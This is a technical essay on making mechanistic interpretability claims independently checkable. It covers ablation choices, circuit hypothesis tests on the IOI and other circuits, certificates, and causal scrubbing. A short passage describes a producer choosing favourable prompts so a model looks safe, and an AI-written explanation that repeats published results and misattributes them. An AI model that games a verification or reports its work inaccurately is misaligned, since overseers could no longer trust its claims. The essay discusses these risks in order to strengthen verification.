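# Making mechanistic interpretability claims independently checkable

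## What it takes to check an explanation of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by describing the computation inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, produces this computation by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good. Researchers then try to work out what procedure the weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) splits this work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing whether the proposal is right.

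Usually the same people do all three. That is tolerable while explanations serve mainly as leads for further research, but it becomes a problem once an outsider wants to rely on one. For instance, a company might explain to a regulator why its model refuses dangerous requests. The regulator needs a way to test that explanation without trusting the company, and preferably without redoing its research. Mathematics mostly works like this, since a proof may take years to find and days to check. It is much less clear that explanations of neural networks can work the same way.

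### Transformers, circuits and ablation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a "residual stream". The stream starts as the token's vector, and every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream carries information from each layer to later ones and does no processing itself.

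The layers alternate between two kinds. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one position to another. Leaving out some scaling, the output of a head at position t is

h(t) = Σₛ A(t,s) · W · x(s)

where x(s) is the residual stream at position s, A(t,s) is the share of attention that position t pays to position s, and W is a fixed matrix that sets what the head passes on from wherever it attends. So where a head attends and what it copies from there are separate matters, and a claim about a head has to cover both. After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

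An activation is any value the network computes while processing one input. The computational graph is the whole network drawn as operations (nodes) and the values passed between them (edges). A circuit is a subset of that graph that somebody claims is responsible for a given behaviour.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example of a circuit, found in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues attributed most of this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the output.

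To test a claim like this, researchers replace activations and see what changes. This is ablation, and it comes in three common forms:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. A Name Mover Head then contributes nothing at all to the residual stream.
- Mean ablation substitutes the activation's average over some reference set of inputs. The head then still signals that a name is coming, but no longer which one.
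- Resampling ablation substitutes the value from the network's run on another input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one saves an activation from "The Louvre is in", inserts it into the run on "The Colosseum is in", and watches the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".

Zero ablation replaces an activation with an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on that activation having roughly its usual size. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep whatever is constant. The reference set therefore determines what the experiment tests. In Wang and colleagues' original sentences, one name always repeats, and averaging over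 them would have preserved that clue, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead. Mean ablation inserts one average activation, which may be a value that no real input produces, while resampling inserts many real activations and averages their effects (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

### "This head copies the name"

Claims in this field are often a short sentence about a component, supported by a few plots and well-chosen examples. The Name Mover claim has better support than most. Wang and colleagues showed that three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Over 500 samples, the attention a head put on a name correlated with how much it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (above 0.81). They then computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and counted how often that name was among the top five logits.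 The name did so more than 95% of the time for the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Replacing the heads' direct contribution to the output also reduced the model's preference for the correct name.

It is still unclear what would refute "this head copies the name". If a sceptic ablates one of the heads and the model still answers "Mary", that is only weak evidence against the claim, because GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over the copying when the usual ones are ablated. The sceptic might instead find the head doing something else entirely. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which infers heads' functions from their weights, confirms the name copying but also finds many other relations in the same heads. The claim is then true but incomplete, and a reader can't tell from it how complete it was meant to be.

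In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often claims are worded more strongly than their evidence supports. They compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the kind of evidence behind each: a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or stronger evidence, such as a demonstration that no other mechanism would do. A plot of attention shows a correlation, so "this head performs X" is two levels stronger than the evidence. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. I would not rely on the exact share, since language models did the rating and one of them gave 54% in one procedure and 42% in another. Joshi and colleagues also warn that the figure describes wording and is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

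Someone who wanted to test the Name Mover claim without consulting its authors would need:

- The exact network and components. Here these are GPT-2 small and heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head), acting at the last token of the sentence.
- The declared domain, meaning the exact set or distribution of inputs over which the claim is supposed to hold. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that results from replacing activations do not extend beyond the prompts tested.
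- The intervention, including the replacement value and the inputs it comes from.
- The measure of faithfulness, that is, of how closely the explanation matches what the network does. Probability, accuracy and the difference between two logits can all give different verdicts. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often leave this choice implicit, along with the replacement value and the reference inputs.
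- A number that would count as failure, fixed before anyone runs the test. Without one, in the view set out in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a reader cannot tell a researcher who found the mechanism from one who fitted a story to noise, and a claim that does badly can quietly shrink into a weaker one.
- The assumptions that lead from the number to the claim. An ablation effect may, for example, travel along a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reports an audit of ten papers, chosen to span the field, in which no paper had a section setting such assumptions out.

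Most items on this list are routine details that careful papers already report. The last is harder to provide, and older work in computer science explains why.

### Producer, checker and certificate

RSA-250 is a 250-digit number, the product of two 125-digit primes. Finding those primes took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). A laptop can check the answer in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the primes. Eric Lu broke the record in September 2026 by factoring RSA-260, and PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) prints the larger of its two factors. A reader can divide RSA-260 by that number and see that nothing is left over, without needing to know who Lu is, how Lu found the factor, or whether the website is reliable.

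Lu is the producer here, the party that supplies the claim. The reader is the checker, who tests it without trusting the producer. The factor is a certificate: data supplied with a claim that lets a checker confirm it by a fixed procedure. (Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard. It is hard by every method made public.)

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) turned this arrangement into a principle for writing software. An ordinary program returns only an answer, and the user has to hope that the program has no bug. A certifying algorithm also returns a "witness" that proves the answer is correct. The paper's opening example is the problem of colouring the points of a diagram red and green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. If this is possible, the program outputs the colouring, and the checker looks at each line. If it is impossible,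 the program outputs a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours must alternate around a loop, which can't be done with an odd number of lines, so the loop proves that no colouring works. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the loop, or why one always exists when no colouring works.

McConnell and colleagues require both a simple checker and that the user can see why the witness proves the answer. Interpretability is weakest on the second requirement. A one-line argument shows that the odd loop rules out a colouring. Anyone with the weights can recompute a copy score of 95%, but no argument that short leads from the score to the claim that "this head copies the name".

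Proof-carrying code, which George Necula presented in 1997, applies the same idea to a producer who may be hostile. Suppose a stranger supplies a small program to run inside the core of an operating system, where a bad memory access could crash the machine. The machine's owner publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what the program may do. The stranger attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the owner checks the proof with a short, trusted validator. The usual alternative is a cryptographic signature from a trusted author, which Necula called weak in *Proof-Carrying Code* because trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. With a proof, the owner doesn't have to trust the program's author. If someone tampers with the program and the validator still accepts it, the altered program is also safe.

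In Necula's scheme the checker writes the policy, but in interpretability the producer normally picks the claim, the inputs and the measure. A certificate may therefore be valid for a statement the checker had no reason to care about.

### Three strengths of artifact

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, applied the idea of proof-carrying code to transformers, noting that researchers rarely package interpretability results so that others can verify them. Andric also distinguishes certificates that report a measurement from proofs that cover every input. A statistical guarantee is stronger than a measurement but weaker than a proof, and the three support very different conclusions.

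A rerunnable measurement records what happened on particular inputs. The producer provides the network, the inputs and the procedure, and the checker repeats the computation and compares the numbers. This catches invented results and some bugs, but it covers only the listed inputs, and there can be very few of them. One of Andric's results for GPT-2 small is based on two prompts.

A statistical guarantee covers a distribution. If the checker draws n inputs independently from the declared domain and scores each one as a pass or a fail, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

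true pass rate ≥ measured pass rate − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 generated sentences, and it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. At 95% confidence the margin is 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate over sentences of that kind is at least 98.9%. With 100 sentences the margin would be 12 points. The same calculation applies to scores from an ablated network. But it bounds only the average, which hardly changes when the explanation fails badly on a rare input.

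A proof over every input in a declared domain leaves none of them unchecked. If the domain is small, the proof can consist of running the network on every input. For example, 15 templates filled with two different names from a list of 100, one of 20 places and one of 20 objects yield about 59 million sentences, which is feasible to run. But there are around 10⁷⁰ possible strings of 15 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of some 50,000, so a proof about all of them has to be derived from the weights. A proof can also be uninformative, such as a proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of every network over every domain.

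These differences matter more when the producer has a stake in the answer. A company that wants its model to look safe can choose prompts that give favorable results, and rerunning the test will reproduce those results exactly. If it draws twenty samples and reports only the best, the chance that a 95% bound is wrong can rise from 5% to as much as 64%, so the checker should draw the sample. A proof doesn't depend on sampling, but the company still chooses what to prove. The company may also want to keep its work secret. Mehlhorn points out in the lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* that the owner of a certifying program may keep it secret and publish only the checker. This would protect a company's method for finding an explanation of its own model, but not the model's weights, because the checker normally needs access to the network being explained.

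AI systems now produce explanations too, and it is hard to tell from the prose how they arrived at them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a model's answer to a question about the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small. The answer lists heads with their roles and explains the mechanism step by step, but it mostly repeats the published result, which it credits to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A test on the network would confirm its claim that heads 9.6 and 9.9 are Name Movers. For a network that nobody has studied, an answer could read just as well without any evidence to support it, and only a test on the network would reveal that.

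## Circuit claims as ablation hypotheses that can fail

The requirements for testing the Name Mover claim carry over to a whole circuit, with one addition, a comparison group. For the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, which researchers call the IOI circuit (for indirect object identification), a checker could fix these five things before running anything:

- Declared domain: sentences from the 15 templates.
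- Score: the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for the full model.
- Ablation rule: keep the 26 heads at the token positions where the circuit uses them, which is 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. Mean-ablate every other head, using three-name sentences from the same template, and leave the MLP layers alone.
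- Tolerance: how far the score may fall before the claim fails. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, which passes if the limit is 85% and fails if it is 90%.
- Comparison group: what else goes through the same test. If random sets of heads also kept 80%, then 87% would mean little.

The hypothesis is then that the 26 heads alone keep at least 85% of the logit difference on these sentences, and keep more of it than nine in ten random circuits of the same size. Anyone with the weights can test this hypothesis, and it may turn out to be false. But it no longer covers what each head does. Testing the heads' roles requires causal scrubbing, a stricter form of resampling.

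### Three tests for an ideal circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims of this kind into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, and rejects it if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if H₀ is true.

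Below, M is the model, C the circuit, C̄ the rest of the network, and s the score on an input x. To run C alone, Shi and colleagues mostly used resampling ablation, replacing the values on edges outside C with those from a similar sentence with different key words.

Equivalence comes first. If the circuit does the whole job, neither it nor the model should regularly outscore the other:

H₀: | P( s(C(x)) > s(M(x)) ) − ½ | < ε

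The test checks whether the circuit outscores the model on about half of all inputs. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so "about half" means between 40% and 60%. Because the test ignores the size of each difference, a circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input fails, while one that scores much worse on half the inputs and slightly better on the other half passes.

The independence test concerns what remains after someone removes the circuit:

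H₀: s(C̄(x)) is independent of s(M(x))

The null hypothesis is that the score of the network left after removing the circuit carries no information about the full model's score on the same input. The test runs both on many inputs and computes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the two lists of scores. HSIC is a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships. The test then repeatedly shuffles one list to break the pairing and recomputes HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the real pairing. A low p-value indicates that the supposedly irrelevant part of the network still carries information about how well the full model does on the task.

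For minimality, the circuit should contain no useless edges. Let δ(e, C) be the average change in the score, ignoring its sign, when one removes edge e from C. Even a useless edge may change the score a little, so the test needs to know how much change to expect from one. Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output, which produces an "inflated" circuit C′, and then remove one of the added edges, e′. They assume that random additions are useless, and repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times. For each edge e of the original circuit, the null hypothesis is

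H₀: P( δ(e, C) > δ(e′, C′) ) > 0.9

Under H₀, removing edge e changes the score more than removing a randomly added edge does in nine of ten cases. Rejecting H₀ marks e as unnecessary, and one unnecessary edge makes the circuit fail. Because testing many edges would flag some by chance, Shi and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges. In a circuit of 200 edges, an edge then needs a p-value below 0.00025 to count as unnecessary. The correction favors the producer, since adding edges to a circuit makes each unnecessary one harder to detect. Removing edges one at a time is only one way to define minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four definitions, the strictest of which requires that no smaller circuit works.

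Two of the six circuits come from Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. One reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence. The induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The induction circuit continues repeated text, for instance completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The IOI and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

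| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where the circuit outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | pass (scores identical) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Tracr, proportion | pass (scores identical) | pass (1.000) | pass |
| Induction | fail (3%) | pass (0.669) | pass |
| Docstring | fail (10%) | fail (0.01) | pass |
| IOI | fail (24%) | fail (0.01) | fail |
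| Greater-than | fail (7%) | fail (0.000) | fail |

(The caption of the corresponding table in the paper has the ticks the wrong way round. The text makes clear that a tick is a pass.)

The Tracr circuits match their models exactly, so neither ever outperforms the other and the equivalence test can't be run. Shi and colleagues count these circuits as passing by construction, although the formula taken literally would reject them. The main text treats the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges are distinguishable from randomly added edges.

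A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still give the right answers. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the published IOI circuit picks the same name as the intact model on 99% of held-out prompts, though usually by a smaller margin. The docstring circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of prompts, so it reproduces the behaviour badly even if it is minimal.

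### Passing because the data are few

In all three tests, H₀ is the hypothesis that favors the circuit, namely that it is as good as the model, complete, or free of useless edges. A pass means only that the data did not refute H₀, either because the circuit is good or because there was too little data to show that it is bad.

A poor circuit can pass the equivalence test if it is tested on few inputs. With six inputs and ε = 0.1, a circuit that does worse than the model on all six still passes (p = 0.051). With 20 inputs, a circuit that does better than the model on only five, which is about the IOI circuit's actual rate, passes easily (p = 0.13). With 100 inputs, a circuit with the same rate fails (p ≈ 0.001). So a producer who wants a pass has a reason to test on as few inputs as possible, while a checker wants many. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence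 and independence tests miss a real failure. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 text sequences, and I would want to see that result repeated on more.

The remedy is to make the producer demonstrate equivalence. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* does this for the claim that two interventions do equal damage. The claim passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 0.10 percentage points of zero. With too little data, the interval is too wide and the claim fails. Applying this rule to Shi and colleagues' test would require the interval for the circuit's share of wins to lie between 40% and 60%. Even a circuit that won exactly half the time would need about 70 inputs to pass. The sample size also has to be fixed in advance, unless the checker uses intervals that remain valid when the results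 are checked repeatedly as inputs are added, such as those in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026).

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Shi and colleagues' other two tests already put the burden on the producer, because here a circuit passes when the test rejects H₀. Both use random circuits as the comparison group. Let F(C) be the average squared gap between the circuit's score and the model's, so that lower is better, and let R be a random circuit. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is

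H₀: P( F(C) < F(R) ) < 0.9

The null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit beats fewer than nine in ten random circuits at matching the model. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so a candidate has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

Random circuits are harder to beat when they contain more of the model. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the model, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits containing 90% of it. The 90% result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random circuit missing a tenth of the model has probably lost some edge that the task needs. Part of the result therefore reflects the damage caused by removing edges at random.

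For partial necessity, one removes the circuit and compares the damage with that from removing a random one:

H₀: P( F(C̄) > F(R̄) ) ≤ 0.9

The null hypothesis is that removing the candidate circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit in at most nine cases out of ten. All four circuits found in trained models passed the test when the random circuits came from outside the candidate circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from anywhere in the model.

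Strangely, for IOI and greater-than, ablating the entire model by resampling did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by. Removing edges from least to most important was more informative, showing that about half the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

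The IOI circuit is much better than a random part of GPT-2 small, but it is incomplete and includes unnecessary edges. These findings hold only for one score and one ablation rule.

### How much depends on the ablation rule

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* had shown in the same year how much these choices matter. It breaks an ablation into six decisions, which seven earlier studies had each combined differently: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what value to insert, at which token positions, whether to destroy the signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

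For the IOI circuit, reasonable alternatives moved the score from 87% to above 100% or below 0%. The circuit is defined by particular edges at particular positions, so ablating all other edges, position by position, matches it most closely. That version gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. The score was also higher for sentences with the names in one order than in the other, and it rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

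The order of the arithmetic also affected the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking the percentage. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher values, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes extreme values like these to division by a logit difference close to zero, rather than to a serious defect in the circuit. That seems right for the outliers, but it is less clear whether it explains the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

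Some of the disagreement is about what the circuit is supposed to explain. In the Tracr model that computes proportions, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit, whereas resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge can be left out. Automatic circuit-finding methods appeared to get this model wrong when they were scored against a circuit defined by a different ablation rule from their own. They recovered the circuit perfectly when the rules matched.

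Geng and colleagues tested whether the ablation rule also changes which of two circuits looks better. They made many variants of published circuits by swapping edges while keeping the size fixed. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the one with the better faithfulness score also gave the model's answer more often on new prompts (for greater-than, whether it gave a valid later year more often). On greater-than, the variant with the better score did worse in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the zero-ablation errors, it did worse by 26 percentage points on average. On IOI, mean ablation was the least reliable, with 24.7% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6.1% for resampling.

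Resampling had an advantage partly because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure the reference answers. Even so, it put 13% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order, depending on the method, among circuits that automatic methods had found in trained language models.

A claim about edges also needs a test that keeps only those edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the common shortcut of keeping every outgoing edge of each component in a circuit can raise the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

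### Floors, ceilings and matched controls

Even a fully specified test can be coded incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that was meant to zero one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed part of every head's output. On a task of copying a repeated word, its results barely correlated with those of a corrected version (0.057), and the two versions' top five heads did not overlap. A checker who reran the original code would have reproduced the wrong answer. Huang's corrected code includes a test that it zeroes only the requested head.

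The score must also be sensitive to the ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and 0.0% of a set of addition problems. Its accuracy on addition cannot fall any further, and ablating an important head can leave its copying answers unchanged. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes in both cases.

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying problems, then measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

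The evidence that these heads specialize in copying is weak. They also affected the addition problems, and their effects on the two tasks differed only somewhat more than those of random heads (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun that Huang had committed to reporting, the evidence was even weaker (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the heads that Huang selected did pass this test.

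The number of random draws limits how strong such evidence can be. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that selected heads restored 40.9% of GPT-2's performance on the IOI task, against 23.3% for random sets of the same size. Without this comparison, 40.9% would look more impressive than it is. But the paper used only three random sets, and by Huang's method, beating all three gives a p-value no lower than 0.25.

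Sometimes the comparison group shows that the test itself is broken. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn made-up labels from examples in the prompt. In one, Qwen3-4B, they kept only the heads in their proposed circuit at the final position and replaced all other heads' outputs. The score was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, and the intact model scored 1.13. With replacement values averaged over ordinary text, the circuit scored −0.79, random heads −0.83, and no heads at all −0.82. These similar scores show that the replacement had damaged the model so much that no set of heads could have passed, so the circuit's low score does not refute it.

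Gao and Gao then took replacement values from similar prompts with the same pair of labels. The intact model scored 1.14, a slightly enlarged circuit 0.67, random heads 0.16 and no heads 0.19, so the test could now distinguish the circuit from both controls. An earlier version had mixed prompts with different label pairs, and that mistake alone changed results by up to 1.

Random heads are an imperfect control because ablating them may change the network's activations less than ablating the component being tested. A size-matched null corrects for this. Replacing a component's output x with its average x̄ is the same as adding x̄ − x to it. The null adds the entries of x̄ − x in shuffled order, so the change has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer corresponds to what the component computed. If the shuffled change does as much harm, the harm from the original ablation is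 weak evidence about the component's function.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* applied this test to image classifiers, using 50,000 images. In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. The test can detect differences, since in another classifier, DeiT-Small, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their shuffled nulls.

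Comparing against one shuffle is not enough, though. In the largest MambaVision model, three blocks seemed to matter for what they computed when the comparison used one shuffle, but none of them did when it used ten. Blocks can also be important together even when removing any one of them is harmless. Removing all the attention blocks of the smallest model at once did about seven times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, far more than size-matched changes to the same blocks did.

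Controls don't always change a language model's activations by the same amount as the interventions they are meant to check. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a control in Llama-3.2-3B that changed them about 1.9 times as much. A shuffled-label control of comparable size reproduced most of the apparent effect.

If a claimed circuit is small enough, a checker can test every alternative instead of a random sample. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) tested all the pairs in five small language models that also have 144 heads, and in each model only one pair was sufficient for the task. This is much stronger evidence than beating 100 random pairs, but the number of alternatives grows quickly with the size of the circuit, and there are more than 10²⁸ possible sets of 26 heads.

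Even the result of an exhaustive search depends on the pass threshold. The same work followed one model through the later part of its training, and its best pair crossed the threshold twice while the model's task accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist misleading inputs. Both needed circuits of the same size to reach 85% faithfulness on the IOI task, but the ordinary model needed a much larger circuit to get close to 100%. A producer who can choose the threshold after seeing these results can choose which model appears to have the simpler circuit.

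## Causal scrubbing: testing an explanation by swapping activations

An explanation of what each head in a circuit does also implies that some activations can be swapped without making the network perform worse. If a Name Mover Head passes on only the name "Mary", its activation on one sentence should be interchangeable with its activation on any other sentence where the answer is "Mary". *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this idea into a general test. It simultaneously performs all the swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is correct, and measures how much worse the network does.

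### Which swaps a hypothesis allows

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a separate write-up of the same work, describe a hypothesis as an account of what information is present in each part of a model and how the model combines it. Formally it has three parts:

- G, a computational graph of the network. It usually ends with the loss, a number that is higher the worse the network does on an input.
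- I, a smaller graph whose nodes are named features, such as "the string starts with an open parenthesis".
- c, a map that assigns each feature in I to a node in G. Different features go to different nodes, and if two features are connected in I, their nodes must be connected in G.

The map determines only which inputs should give interchangeable activations, namely those on which the feature has the same value. It does not specify how an activation encodes its feature. A node of G with no assigned feature is supposed to be irrelevant, so its activation may come from any input in the dataset.

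A researcher can draw G differently from the network's usual layout, as long as the output stays the same on every input. For example, they can split a head's output into a predicted part and an error, then hypothesise that only the predicted part matters.

### The algorithm on three dice

A toy network adapted from one of Redwood Research's examples receives three dice rolls (x, y, z) and computes whether x or y is above 3. Node A outputs 1 if x is above 3, node B outputs 1 if y is above 3, and node C passes on z. Node D receives all three outputs and outputs "yes" if A or B is 1.

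Under the hypothesis, which is correct, A represents "x is above 3", B represents "y is above 3", D represents "at least one of x and y is above 3", and C is irrelevant. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the inputs.

1. Draw a reference input and keep its correct answer. Say it is (5, 2, 6), so the answer is "yes".
2. D should depend only on whether x or y is above 3, so draw another input on which that feature has the same value, say (1, 4, 3).
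3. Do the same for each node that feeds D and has a feature. On (1, 4, 3), x is not above 3, so for A draw any input where that is also the case, say (2, 6, 6). For B draw one where y is above 3, say (3, 5, 1).
4. C has no feature, so take its activation from a random input, say (6, 1, 4). If D had several irrelevant inputs, they would all come from the same random draw. Otherwise the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided up the irrelevant part of the network.
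5. Continue back to the network's own inputs. A should depend only on x, so it receives x = 2 along with y and z from a random input. B receives y = 5, and its x and z are random.
6. Compute forwards. A gives 0, B gives 1, C gives 4, and D answers "yes". Compare this with the correct answer from step 1.

The answer is right, although none of the values that produced it came from the reference input. Repeating the procedure for many reference inputs gives an average loss for the scrubbed network. If a node feeds two later nodes, each later node gets a separately drawn version of it.

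With this hypothesis, the toy network never makes a mistake. If the hypothesis is instead that only x matters, B takes its value from a random input, and the network gets a quarter of its answers wrong. A smaller error in the hypothesis, such as putting the threshold for x at 4 instead of 3, makes the network get an eighth of its answers wrong.

### Percentage of loss recovered

The score places the scrubbed network's loss on a scale between two reference points:

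loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network. L_random is its loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs, so that each output is scored against the correct answer for a different input. If L_random is 0.70, L_scrubbed is 0.16 and L_model is 0.10, the score is (0.70 − 0.16) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 90%.

In the dice example, the natural loss is the error rate. Shuffling gives 37.5% errors, so the explanation that leaves out y scores 33% and the one with the wrong threshold scores 67%. The score can be negative, if scrubbing does more damage than shuffling, or above 100%, if scrubbing improves the network.

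A score of 100% means only that the average loss did not change, which is true of some false hypotheses. A hypothesis under which every detail of the input matters also scores 100%, because it allows no swaps.

### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that it hasn't opened. The model classified 99.99% of random strings correctly.

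The researchers had already studied this model by hand. Their first formal hypothesis was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 represent whether the counts are equal, that head 2.1 represents whether the order is valid, and that no other component's direct contribution to the output matters. This hypothesis scored 88%.

A plot of head 2.0's effect on the output showed that it pushed the model towards "unbalanced" on strings such as "))((", which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. Under the original explanation, head 2.0 should have treated these like any other string with equal counts. The researchers changed the feature to "the counts are equal and the first parenthesis is open", and the score rose to 93%. They would not have found the error from the 88% score alone, because the two features agree on most strings.

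They then added claims about how the heads get their information.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy of scrubbed model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0: equal counts. Head 2.1: valid order | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check the first parenthesis | 93% | 91% |
| Adding how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% | 87% |
| Adding how head 2.1 gets its information | 84% | 88% |
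| Adding both | 72% | 82% |

The third hypothesis is that head 0.0 computes the proportion of open parentheses, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 read it from the position of the first parenthesis. The evidence for head 0.0's part is fairly thin, because the score was still 84% when the researchers replaced its output on this route with a random one.

The explanation of head 2.1 scored only 77% at first. Under this explanation, the head's input at each position can come from a different string, and the head signals "unbalanced" if it detects a problem at any position. With up to 40 draws, a stray "unbalanced" signal is likely. The researchers had also assumed that head 0.0 attends only to the current and later positions, but it attends a little to earlier ones. Adjusting the feature to account for this raised the score to 84%.

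A more specific explanation allows more swaps, so it tends to score lower even when the added detail is true. The test of the most detailed hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in one run. Comparing its 72% score with the 93% of a much vaguer hypothesis is therefore a poor way to judge which explanation is better.

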